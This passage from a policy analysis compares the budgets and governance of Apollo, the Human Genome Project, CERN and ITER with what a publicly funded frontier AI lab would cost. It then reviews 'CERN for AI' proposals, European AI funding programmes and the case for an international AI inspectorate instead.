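Those who think a safety lab need not train frontier models argue that outsiders are more useful doing work that companies neglect. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, compares such work to fitting "seat belts and catalytic converters". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it takes much less money than the leading companies have, and gave as examples tools that detect faked media and systems for auditing models. Biderman adds that the public needs experts who understand the technology and have no financial interest in its success. Anthropic's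 researchers cannot easily fill that role, because many of them hold very valuable shares.

The opposing view is that outsiders learn too little about frontier AI, and learn it too late. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in 2026, argued that nobody can witness the leading edge of AI without "going in". Several economists and philosophers who study AI left universities for AI companies at about the same time. Their moves are ambiguous evidence for this view, since Anthropic pays an entry-level economist nearly three times a typical professor's salary. Hashim also worries that people who make such moves will become less willing to criticise their employers. Farhadi's departure from Ai2 is better evidence that scale itself matters to researchers, because he said he left to do work he could not do there.

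Outsiders can do much of the examination of frontier models without training any, if the companies give them access. Anthropic has promised to bring in outside evaluators, and a team that costs a few hundred million dollars a year could learn a great deal from early and thorough access. The team would depend on the company's goodwill unless a law guaranteed that access. A donor who wants independent scrutiny would therefore do better to fund such teams and push for such a law than to spend a hundred times as much on a rival model.

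Access to existing models helps much less when a lab wants to replace the usual design with a safer one. LawZero and SSI both believe that the leading companies are building AI the wrong way, and neither could learn whether its own alternative works by inspecting Claude more closely. Small experiments can rule out bad ideas cheaply, but a design that is safe in a small model may fail in a much more capable one. Testing for that requires training the alternative at close to full scale, and so far only companies and their investors have paid for experiments of that size.

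## Apollo, the Human Genome Project, CERN and ITER as cost benchmarks

Governments have sometimes paid for research on the scale of a frontier lab. The Apollo programme cost the United States about $24 billion a year in today's money, close to the $23 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on R&D in early 2026. Three other public projects give a better idea of what states normally pay. The Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and several plans for a joint public AI laboratory are named after it. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union and six countries are building in southern France.

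### What each project cost

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Dreier (2020) notes in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* that NASA's own total, $25.4 billion, is nearly the same. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The investor Tunguz puts that year's spending at $59 billion in 2025 dollars, which seems to be NASA's whole budget. Apollo and related programmes accounted for about 60% of NASA's spending in this period. If the share was the same in 1966, they cost roughly $35 billion that year.

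The genome project was much cheaper. The yearly figures for American funding in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, before adjusting for inflation, with a peak of $437 million in 2003. Only a small part of this paid for sequencing human DNA; the rest went to new technology, the genomes of other organisms, and research on ethics and law. The department's final account, *Human Genome Project*, gives a total of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices, these two totals come to between $6 billion and $7 billion in today's money. Other countries also contributed, and NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a history by the US institute that led much of the work, says that precise accounting across all the funders was difficult.

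CERN has run since 1954 and has no planned end, so only its annual cost is comparable. It spent CHF 1.40 billion in 2025, about $1.7 billion, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*. Its member states supplied 85% of its income.

ITER's cost is the hardest to establish. The partners' 2001 plan put construction at about €5.9 billion in 2008 prices. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) adds two increases of $5.2 billion each to a later estimate of $10 billion, for a total of $20.4 billion. But it also reports that the United States had contributed $2.9 billion, about 9% of the international total, which implies about $32 billion overall. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which relays an article from The Economist, gives $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars.

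The higher figure is more plausible. The European Union's ITER agency put its own costs at €21.2 billion before the latest delay, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*, and Europe pays for less than half of the construction. However, the €21.2 billion also includes running and dismantling the reactor.

| Project | Money of the day | 2025 dollars | Period | Average per year, 2025 dollars |
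|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $25.8bn | $309bn | 1960–1973 | $24bn |
| Human Genome Project (US funding) | $3.7bn | $6–7bn | 1990–2003 | $0.5bn |
| CERN | CHF 1.4bn in 2025 | $1.7bn in 2025 | Since 1954 | $1.7bn (2025 only) |
| ITER | No agreed total | About $34bn | 2007–2039 (planned) | About $1bn |

These averages happen to be close to the costs of the three targets a funder could choose. The genome project's budget would pay for a team of 200 safety researchers, with some left for compute. CERN's would cover about 70% of the research compute that a lab a year behind Anthropic would have needed in early 2026. Only Apollo's would have paid for a lab on par with the leading labs.

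### The same shares of today's economy

Adjusting only for inflation understates how large Apollo was, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1960s. Dreier calculated in *Project Apollo 1960* that a project taking the same share of the economy in 2020 would have cost $655 billion. That is about $50 billion a year.

The peak was higher still. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put NASA's budget at about 0.8% of US output at Apollo's height. Their conversion to today's economy is:

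0.8% × $30.5 trillion = $244 billion a year

Tunguz puts the share at 0.7%, which would give about $214 billion. Both figures cover all of NASA. Apollo and related programmes alone would come to about $146 billion, three-fifths of the higher figure.

The next table puts the other projects and Anthropic's costs on the same scale. The shares for CERN and ITER are rough estimates of their cost relative to their members' combined economic output. ITER's share is an average because nobody has a reliable figure for its most expensive year.

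| Spending | Share of output | Same share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $244bn |
| Apollo and related programmes at the peak | About 0.5% | $146bn |
| Anthropic's five largest compute deals, yearly average | 0.34% | $103bn |
| Anthropic's R&D, early 2026 | 0.08% | $23bn |
| CERN, members' contributions | 0.006% | $1.8bn |
| Human Genome Project, 2003 | 0.004% | $1.2bn |
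| ITER, average | 0.001% | $0.4bn |

The United States could therefore afford a frontier lab. A budget at NASA's peak share would cover Anthropic's five largest compute deals more than twice over. In less than two years, it would total the $447.5 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay by the end of 2030. No donor has an income that large. The money also would not depend on the price of AI shares, although tax revenue would fall too in a severe crash.

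But $244 billion a year would not replace the whole commercial industry. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a government making its largest peacetime research effort would add about a quarter to what companies already spend. It also would not keep even one lab at the frontier indefinitely. An R&D bill of $23 billion that tripled every year would pass $244 billion in a little over two years.

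Public spending on big science is normally far lower. CERN, ITER and the genome project each took a share of economic output less than a tenth as large as the share of US output that Anthropic's R&D would take. Publicly funding a frontier lab would therefore be a much bigger commitment than funding another CERN.

### How much compute the money would buy

Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a national AI project could assemble if the US government spent on it as it had on Apollo. They also considered spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. At its peak, that project took 0.4% of US output, a share equal to $122 billion today. They measured computing power by the number of floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, in the largest training run the project could carry out.

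Their calculation starts with $244 billion a year for three years. They assume that 80% of this, or $195 billion, buys hardware. At mid-2025 prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought 22 billion operations a second, and they expect each later year's money to buy 30% more than the year before. Three years of purchases are then worth 3.99 times the first year's (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed, and the chips do useful work 40% of the time. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

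$195 billion × 3.99 × 22 billion × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million = about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

As a check, they used a second method, which assumed that the government pooled most of the country's AI chips: about $99 billion of existing hardware, after allowing for wear over four years, plus $230 billion a year of new purchases. This would provide the equivalent of 27 million H100s and allow a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

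Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two. It is about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote and 10,000 times the run for OpenAI's GPT-4. At the Manhattan Project's share of output, the first method gives about 6 × 10²⁸, or 150 times the largest run known then.

The machines would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it, particularly if the government used emergency powers to give the project priority.

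The estimate shows what the money could physically buy under favourable assumptions. Berg and Ho assumed ample investment and political support, so their result is not evidence that either would appear. They also did not account for how such large orders would affect chip prices. A real project would need time for smaller experiments before the final run, and more money could shorten that time but not eliminate it.

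The schedule has also slipped, because the three years of spending would have had to start in 2025. A project that started in 2027 would finish around the end of 2029, close to when Epoch AI had expected the industry to carry out such a run anyway. It would get better chips for its money but lose most of the two-year lead that Berg and Ho predicted.

They also found that pooling existing compute, with little new money, would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. This suggests that a government could build a leading safety-focused lab more cheaply than its budget implies, but it would have to take over machines that commercial labs now use. That would change who controls the industry and be much harder politically than giving a grant.

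### Apollo: a goal, a rival and an end date

Apollo got its money because the Soviet Union was ahead in space. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". NASA could answer quickly because it had been studying a Moon landing since 1959. The Planetary Society credits much of the programme's success to its generous early funding, which came when engineers most needed it to solve hard problems.

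The United States has since spent much less on a similar goal. According to Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, while Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, will have spent roughly $105 billion by the equivalent point. He explains that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". Artemis can also reuse knowledge that Apollo had to create, which partly explains the gap. The comparison is still a reason not to treat Apollo's budget as what a rich state will pay for any important project.

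Apollo's funding also ended once the programme had met its goal. NASA's spending fell steeply from the mid-1960s, before anyone had walked on the Moon. After six landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that the programme had accomplished its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

If an AI lab won public money as Apollo did, by promising to build a system of a certain ability before a rival country, the government might lose interest once the system existed, which is when safety researchers would most need to study it. The race would also give the government a reason to discourage delays for safety, much as customers might. A lab with the vaguer goal of keeping AI safe would avoid this deadline, but it would have no specific achievement, like a Moon landing, to promise in return for $244 billion a year.

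### The genome project: a private rival and public data

Of the four projects, the Human Genome Project most resembles a public lab competing with a company. In 1998, eight years after the project began, Craig Venter's company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome independently. In June 2000, Venter stood beside Francis Collins, who led the public effort, as President Clinton announced a working draft, according to Info Nexus' *How the Human Genome Project Transformed Modern Medicine*.

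American funding for the public Human Genome Project grew by 37% in the three years before Celera began competing with it in 1998 and by 30% in the three years after, with no sudden rise. The project may have changed how it spent the money, and it finished two and a half years ahead of its original date. But Congress did not have to multiply the budget to keep up, because a competitor did not add to the three billion letters of DNA that both sides were reading.

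The public project had also agreed in 1996, before Celera existed, on rules for releasing its data quickly. Its scientists published each part of the draft sequence soon after producing it, so no company could own the whole result. The same policy would suit a public AI lab's safety methods and test results. Publishing the frontier models themselves would be riskier, since anyone could use them, including people who wanted to remove their safeguards.

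Funding for the Human Genome Project continued after public attention had faded. The 2000 draft covered 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. By April 2003 researchers had reduced these to fewer than 400, while annual funding rose from $361 million to $437 million. A company has less reason to pay for this finishing work once its rivals have announced a result, so the project supports public funding for slow work on reliability more strongly than it supports funding a race at the frontier.

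### CERN: contributions by treaty

CERN has the most dependable income of the four. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member pays a share based on its national income over the latest three years with available figures. The members' council sets the shares and adopts the budget, each by a two-thirds vote. A member that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4% of the members' total, the United Kingdom 15.1% and Estonia 0.2%, according to CERN.

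The treaty also protects the laboratory from the states that pay for it. Every member has one vote, even though Germany pays over a hundred times as much as Estonia. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The laboratory may not do work for military purposes and must publish its results or make them generally available. None of the donors or investors behind the AI labs has accepted such strict limits in writing. A member can still withdraw from a programme, generally by the end of the financial year after it gives notice, but one departure would rarely cost the laboratory more than a fifth of its contributions.

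A lab the size of Anthropic in early 2026 would need about 15 times what CERN's members now pay. If the members split this in their current shares, Germany's annual contribution would rise from about $0.3 billion to $4.7 billion and the United Kingdom's from $0.2 billion to $3.5 billion. Both countries could afford it, but ministers who agreed would face a larger request the following year.

CERN has also never had to outpace a company, because nobody sells particle collisions, so its members can take their time. They received a feasibility study for its next large collider in March 2025 and expect to consider approving the machine around 2028. It would cost about CHF 15 billion, mostly from the regular budget, according to a CERN brochure. China is considering a similar collider, and the brochure quotes a warning that Europe could lose its lead in particle physics. But a collider that opens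 a few years late can still do nearly all the physics its designers planned, whereas an AI lab that spent three years deciding whether to buy its next computer would no longer be at the frontier.

### ITER: parts instead of cash

ITER's partners contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor. These parts account for more than 80% of the project's total price, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1% each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each member must deliver its parts whatever they cost. This protects the central organisation from some overruns and lets governments spend the money on their own industries, but it also means no one can state the full price. When ITER announced its latest delay in 2024, its director-general declined to give a total, according to Physics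 World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

ITER originally planned to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020. It now expects to begin research in 2034 and full operation in 2039. Michel Claessens, an ITER fellow, told The Economist that each country had insisted on making critical components, which led to a poor division of the work. For example, six members make the magnets and three share the exhaust system. A late part from one country can delay the whole assembly.

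Split manufacture is only one of the causes. Replacing beryllium with tungsten on the reactor's inner wall will add about $1 billion, roughly a fifth of the latest increase, and no one had built a machine like this before. Members also contributed more in cash than in parts in 2024, €386 million compared with €216 million, according to ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The last piece of the reactor's core arrived in October 2026 after 16 years in production, and assembly was running almost half a year ahead of the revised 2024 schedule, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*.

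CERN has had the same trouble on a smaller scale. It expected CHF 12.7 million of special contributions to its collider upgrade in 2025 but recorded only CHF 6.1 million. Brouwer (2026), in *Annual Progress Report for 2025*, blamed delays among outside partners, including late magnets from Japan and late components from the United States that held up work in Canada. The shortfall was manageable because most of CERN's income is cash.

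For an AI lab, the equivalent would be for member governments to contribute data centres on their own soil instead of money. This would be less fragile than ITER's arrangement, because a lab missing one data centre can still train a smaller model, while a reactor missing a section of its wall cannot run. But the lab could not choose the cheapest site or the newest chips, and it would have to get machines in several countries to work together. Governments would still be tempted, because voters can see a data centre and the jobs it brings.

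### A fixed object and a moving position

What all four projects paid for kept its value while the work was being finished. The Moon was no harder to reach when Apollo's engineers needed another year. CERN's newer accelerators still get their particles from ones it built decades ago. If ITER is finished in 2039, it should still let researchers answer most of the questions its designers asked in 2001, although private companies may answer some of them first. One such company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expects to produce its first plasma by 2027.

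AI chips lose their value much faster. Suppose a government buys $100 billion of them and replaces them after four years, the lifetime Berg and Ho assumed. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, replacing the same capacity will cost about $35 billion. Keeping a fixed amount of compute therefore gets cheaper, and a public institute that wanted a large, stable research machine could plan for it much as CERN plans for an accelerator.

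Staying near the frontier gets more expensive every year. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If chips improve by 30% a year, a lab that wants to keep pace must roughly triple its spending each year (4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1). None of the four projects had to sustain growth like that for long. Even the genome project's funding, which rose every year, took more than a decade to grow fivefold, and administrators could forecast its budget.

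Delays that public projects usually survive would do much more damage to a publicly funded frontier AI lab. ITER's date for full operation has slipped by four years since 2016 alone. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a government data centre designed to match the record on its due date but delivered two years late would have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest one.

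Governments also need time to negotiate treaties and approve budgets before a project can buy equipment. CERN's founders signed their convention in July 1953, and it took effect 14 months later. Congress approved American participation in ITER in 2005, the international agreement came into force in 2007, and construction began in 2010. Apollo was much quicker, but still took about five years to go from Kennedy's question to its highest annual spending.

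AI spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because it would soon exceed what any economy can supply. If the growth slows, a public lab's costs will look more like CERN's, large but steady, so governments can share them by formula and protect the funding by treaty. A government that waited until then would save a lot of money, but commercial labs would already have built the most capable systems without its involvement.

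## A "CERN for AI": proposals for a joint public laboratory

Several governments could share the cost of a public AI laboratory, as European states share the cost of CERN. Scientists have called for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years, but people use the name for very different institutions. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use it. That count is second-hand: it comes from a comment below the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which the essay's author drafted with Claude. The proposals themselves support the comment's main point, that the name covers at least four kinds of institution.

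Some people want a public lab that would train its own models and rival the commercial labs. Others want an institute that tests models for safety, which Chatham House points out would need privileged access to companies' models. The European Commission's scientific advisers wanted a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which would provide shared computing for academics. Critics found this plan too narrow, too scattered and without a concrete budget, according to Science|Business' *Science advisors back call*. The most ambitious proposal is a joint project to build frontier models on behalf of many countries.

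Testing institutes and shared computing would leave frontier labs as dependent on customers as they are now. Only a public rival or a joint frontier project could replace commercial revenue.

### The Center for Future Generations' plan

The most detailed budget comes from the Center for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. In September 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, asked the European Union for €30–35 billion over three years. The lab would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips, to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. The plan builds up the sum like this:

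| Item | Assumption | € billion over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | 28% extra within racks, 15% between them | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% use | 1.5 |
| Maintenance and administration | Lump sum | 1 |
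| Total | | 31.5 |

Two of these lines do not quite follow from their assumptions, which imply about €0.9 billion for electricity and at least €5.6 billion for the connections. The two errors almost cancel out, so the total barely changes.

The plan comes to €10.5 billion a year, or about $12 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. That was a generous budget when CFG published it. Anthropic's operating costs in 2024 were $3.37 billion, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year. By early 2026, $12 billion was half of Anthropic's R&D bill, and by the third quarter it was less than a third. The comparison is slightly unfair to the plan, because the lab would own its machines and could keep using them after the three years, whereas Anthropic rents most of its capacity. Even so, the budget would no longer be enough to fund a leading lab.

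CFG intended the lab to explore approaches that companies neglect, rather than beat American companies at their own methods. Juijn and colleagues proposed 3 to 10 research programmes on such approaches, including systems with mathematically provable limits on their behaviour and methods for reading what happens inside a model. They argued that companies mostly copy one another, so a public lab that tried several designs would have a better chance of finding a trustworthy one. This makes the budget look less inadequate, but they still expected whichever design worked best to need a great deal of compute before it could compete.

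A follow-up report, the Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, describes how the lab would be run. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside researchers, as they do at ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams would handle work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. Two independent expert boards would oversee the lab's mission and its decisions to scale up and release systems, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The first members would be EU and neighbouring states, along with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

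The plan divides the lab into two tiers for security. Most research would be fairly open. Models with dangerous capabilities, and some defensive work, would go into an upper tier protected at levels 3 to 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. Model weights would start at level 3 and might move to level 5 later. Level 3 seems low for a lab whose backers present it as a strategic asset, because foreign intelligence services would have a reason to attack it from the beginning.

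The upper tier would also house a unit that collects reports of AI risks and passes them to governments. The unit would be independent of regulators so that companies would have less reason to hide incidents from it.

Paying for the lab is the hardest part. At €10.5 billion a year, it would cost more than three-quarters as much as Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take the money from the existing EU budget. They suggested that member states borrow it jointly, as they did with more than €700 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic, or that the Commission, governments and companies share the cost, with companies paying a large part.

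Borrowing and company contributions would both bring back commercial pressure. If the states borrowed, Juijn and colleagues wrote, the lab would have to "pay for itself". It would sell licences and access to its models, and might rent out spare computing capacity. If companies contributed, they would supply data, infrastructure and experienced staff as well as money, and would turn the research into products. Juijn and colleagues warned that some partners might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and wanted the lab's leaders to set up safeguards against this. Member states could tolerate a bad year more easily than shareholders could, but a lab with a loan to repay would still have a reason to release its models on time.

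### A network, a monopoly and a company

In 2023, two years before he launched LawZero, Yoshua Bengio instead proposed a network of publicly funded nonprofit labs in several countries, which would work on safe AI and on defences against dangerous systems built by others. If one lab failed or strayed from its mission, the others could continue, and joint oversight would make it harder for any one government to use the work for its own ends.

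Bengio's labs would face no product pressure because they would have no customers or investors. They would face pressure from governments instead, as LawZero already does in a mild form. The network would not reduce the pressure on commercial labs, which would continue to sell products.

In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, share the benefits and ban everyone else from similar work, while leaving narrower AI systems alone. Without rivals, the consortium could delay a model for years without losing ground. MAGIC is the only proposal in this section that would end commercial pressure on all frontier development rather than on one lab.

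But MAGIC would create a monopoly on a very powerful technology, and its safety would depend on how the member states behaved towards one another. A government that thought the others were gaining more from the project might demand faster results or start its own secret programme. The proposal leaves open how to make a ban politically possible.

Other proposals would achieve part of this. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for frontier training runs, paired with an international inspectorate. Only countries that made a verifiable promise to use compute safely could import large numbers of chips. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* argues for merging the existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project. A merger would bring in the people and machines that a new public lab would lack, but the labs' current owners would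 have to give up companies worth a trillion dollars or more.

An "Airbus for AI" would be a company that several middle-sized countries fund together to build and sell AI models, just as European governments backed Airbus with repayable loans so that it could compete with American aircraft manufacturers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models.

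An Airbus for AI would still face pressure to sell products, and it would also have political owners. That may suit a country whose main worry is dependence on American suppliers. For safety, it offers little beyond what Anthropic has, except that governments might wait longer for a return on their money. But they might also be more reluctant than ordinary investors to let the company fall behind, because they would be counting on it to make them less dependent.

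### What Europe has paid for

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said "we want to replicate the success of CERN", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The main result is a plan for AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. They are much bigger than the EU's existing AI factories, which connect start-ups and researchers to public supercomputers. Europe had 19 AI factories by July 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

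The EU and national governments would give the gigafactories up to €10 billion, or $11.4 billion (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026), which equals Anthropic's R&D spending for half a year. The Commission had originally planned to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. It hopes that private companies will add at least another €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of the public money was committed at the start, and that most of the rest should come from the EU budget that begins in 2028.

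Including the private money, the total is about what CFG requested, but it would pay for something different. Companies would build and own the data centres, and the EU and 18 member states would buy computing time in them for researchers, businesses and public bodies. These early orders would help the companies find investors. The plan does not include hiring 3,000 people to work on trustworthy AI.

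As of December 2026 the European Commission had not chosen any sites. An informal call had produced 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the Commission's *AI Gigafactories*, and the formal tender opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid three weeks before that deadline. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so this may mean little, but the organisers then extended the deadline repeatedly. Medium-sized sites now have until 4 February 2027. The deadline for the lot that a Spanish consortium hopes to win, apparently the one for the largest sites, moved to 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission plans to choose the winners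 early in 2027.

European governments have also paid for models. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers one team computing time to train an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. It aims for models that "can outperform current global state-of-the-art systems" (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, 2026). In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, whose model should cover all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Computing time alone is unlikely to close the gap with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

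OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 companies, universities and computing centres, started work on open language models in February 2025, with €37 million for three years. The RAISE pilot supports AI for science, mainly through €107 million of grants, including €30 million for models in fields such as materials science and climate change, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*.

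Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has gone furthest with a public model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, as Ai2 does with OLMo. They also designed it to respect data rights and serve minority languages, two aims listed in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI*. The Swiss AI Initiative behind it began with CHF 20 million and more than 10 million hours of chip time on the Alps supercomputer, according to doener's *Swiss AI Initiative Announces 3rd Large Project Call with 2026 Deadlines*. If an hour on one of those chips is worth $2 to $3, the package was worth about $50 million.

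| Programme | Public support | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | Up to €400m of computing equipment each (early 2025 limit) | 19 set up or in progress |
| AI gigafactories | Up to €10bn in total | Bidding open, no sites chosen |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Computing time | Winner chosen in June 2026 |
| RAISE pilot | €107m | Grant calls under way |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37m, partly from the EU | Second year of three |
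| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | CHF 20m and over 10m chip-hours | Apertus released, third round of projects |

RAISE, OpenEuroLLM and the Swiss grant total about $190 million, which is what Anthropic spent on R&D every three days in early 2026. These programmes face no pressure to build products because they are small enough for governments to fund without expecting a return. Apertus shows that a public lab can train and publish a competent model without customers, but not that governments would keep paying if each new version cost several times as much.

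Hoos and Irgens argue that none of the Commission's initiatives resembles CERN. They are the chair and deputy chair of the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI research laboratories. They give six reasons for CERN's success. A treaty founded it, all its money is public, and scientists sit beside political delegates on its council. Its funding is large and lasts for decades, it brings people and machines together in one place, and visiting researchers take what they learn back to their own countries.

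The gigafactories fail most of these tests. They are set up through a tender instead of a treaty, private companies will supply most of the money, and the sites will be in many countries. RAISE uses public money but links existing centres instead of building a new one. CFG's plan would also fail in part, because it is open to company funding. Cairne's version is therefore closest to what someone worried about commercial pressure would want, but it is also the most expensive for taxpayers, since nobody else could help fund it.

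The Commission could fairly defend the gigafactories as industrial policy by arguing that many European researchers and start-ups lack compute now, and that data centres will help them sooner than a new treaty would. But the gigafactories are not a substitute for a lab that decides for itself what to build and when to stop.

### Too slow, too scattered, too poorly paid

The gigafactory tender is the best recent evidence on whether European governments can move quickly enough. The Commission at one stage expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). If it chooses them in early 2027 and each opens within the planned 18 months, they will start work in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after von der Leyen's speech. xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024. The European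 sites will have newer and faster chips than that cluster did, but other developers will also have upgraded theirs by then.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the latest delay "very regrettable". She said member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, and that the Commission had expected four or five applicants but received 77. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, was more critical, telling Lupa.cz that Europe needs to invest massively instead of waiting for more paperwork.

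CERN's start was no faster. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* puts the time between the first public proposal in 1949 and an agreed convention at about three and a half years. CFG hopes to avoid that wait by setting up the lab as a joint undertaking, a kind of EU research partnership that needs no new treaty. But EuroHPC, the body running the gigafactory tender, is a joint undertaking too, so the legal form does not guarantee speed. Giving the lab control of several years' funding up front might help more, because its managers could then sign a compute contract without first asking 18 governments to agree.

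Governments also like to see their contributions spent at home. The tender is for up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states, so no country can host two. Training one large model across distant sites is inefficient, so seven centres cannot easily support one leading lab. Juijn and colleagues would allow at most five computing campuses and a single centre for staff. They note that 16 countries had shared less than €100 million in an earlier language-model programme, far too little for a competitive system. A lab could offer countries shares in its income or access to its models instead of buildings.

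Pay is a smaller problem if governments are willing to depart from civil service scales. CFG's average of €500,000 (about $570,000) a year per employee covers all employment costs and is far above normal public salaries. Other employers would still often outbid the lab. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, and companies now offer leading researchers millions in shares. Juijn and colleagues reply that computing power also attracts researchers, and academic labs cannot provide it. The departures from Ai2 support this argument, since Ali Farhadi left to work at a larger scale. A public lab with 200,000 superchips could have recruited such people, though probably not if it had to wait years for its machines.

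### A new lab or an inspectorate

The strongest criticism on safety grounds comes from people who also want governments to act. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version is a new lab that would try to catch up but stay two or three generations behind the leaders. Such a lab would have little influence over the most dangerous systems, and it could strengthen the belief that every region must have its own frontier models.

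A lack of money alone would not have kept CFG's lab that far behind in early 2026. A lab three months behind Anthropic would have needed about $8 billion a year for research compute, and the plan's $12 billion could have covered both that and the staff. Delay and inexperience would have been bigger obstacles, because the lab would have started with no machines and no team. Later, the money would run short too as the leading labs spent more.

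Whether the lab would add to the race depends on what its funders want from it. If they want a safer design, they can accept being behind the leading labs, which would have little reason to speed up in response. But if their goal is sovereignty, each new American or Chinese model gives them a reason to hurry. European politicians have mostly cited sovereignty, so there is good reason to worry that the lab would add to the race.

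The essay instead proposes an international treaty banning certain dangerous uses or capabilities of AI, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The proposal is based on the view that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly called for some form of international oversight. An inspectorate would need skilled testers and access to companies' models, but no training cluster, so it should cost far less than a frontier lab.

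CFG would reply that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliable, so inspectors who found a dangerous model could not tell its makers how to build a safe one. An inspectorate might also be slow to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which supports an IAEA for AI alongside a US-led partnership, accepts that building such institutions "may take years or decades".

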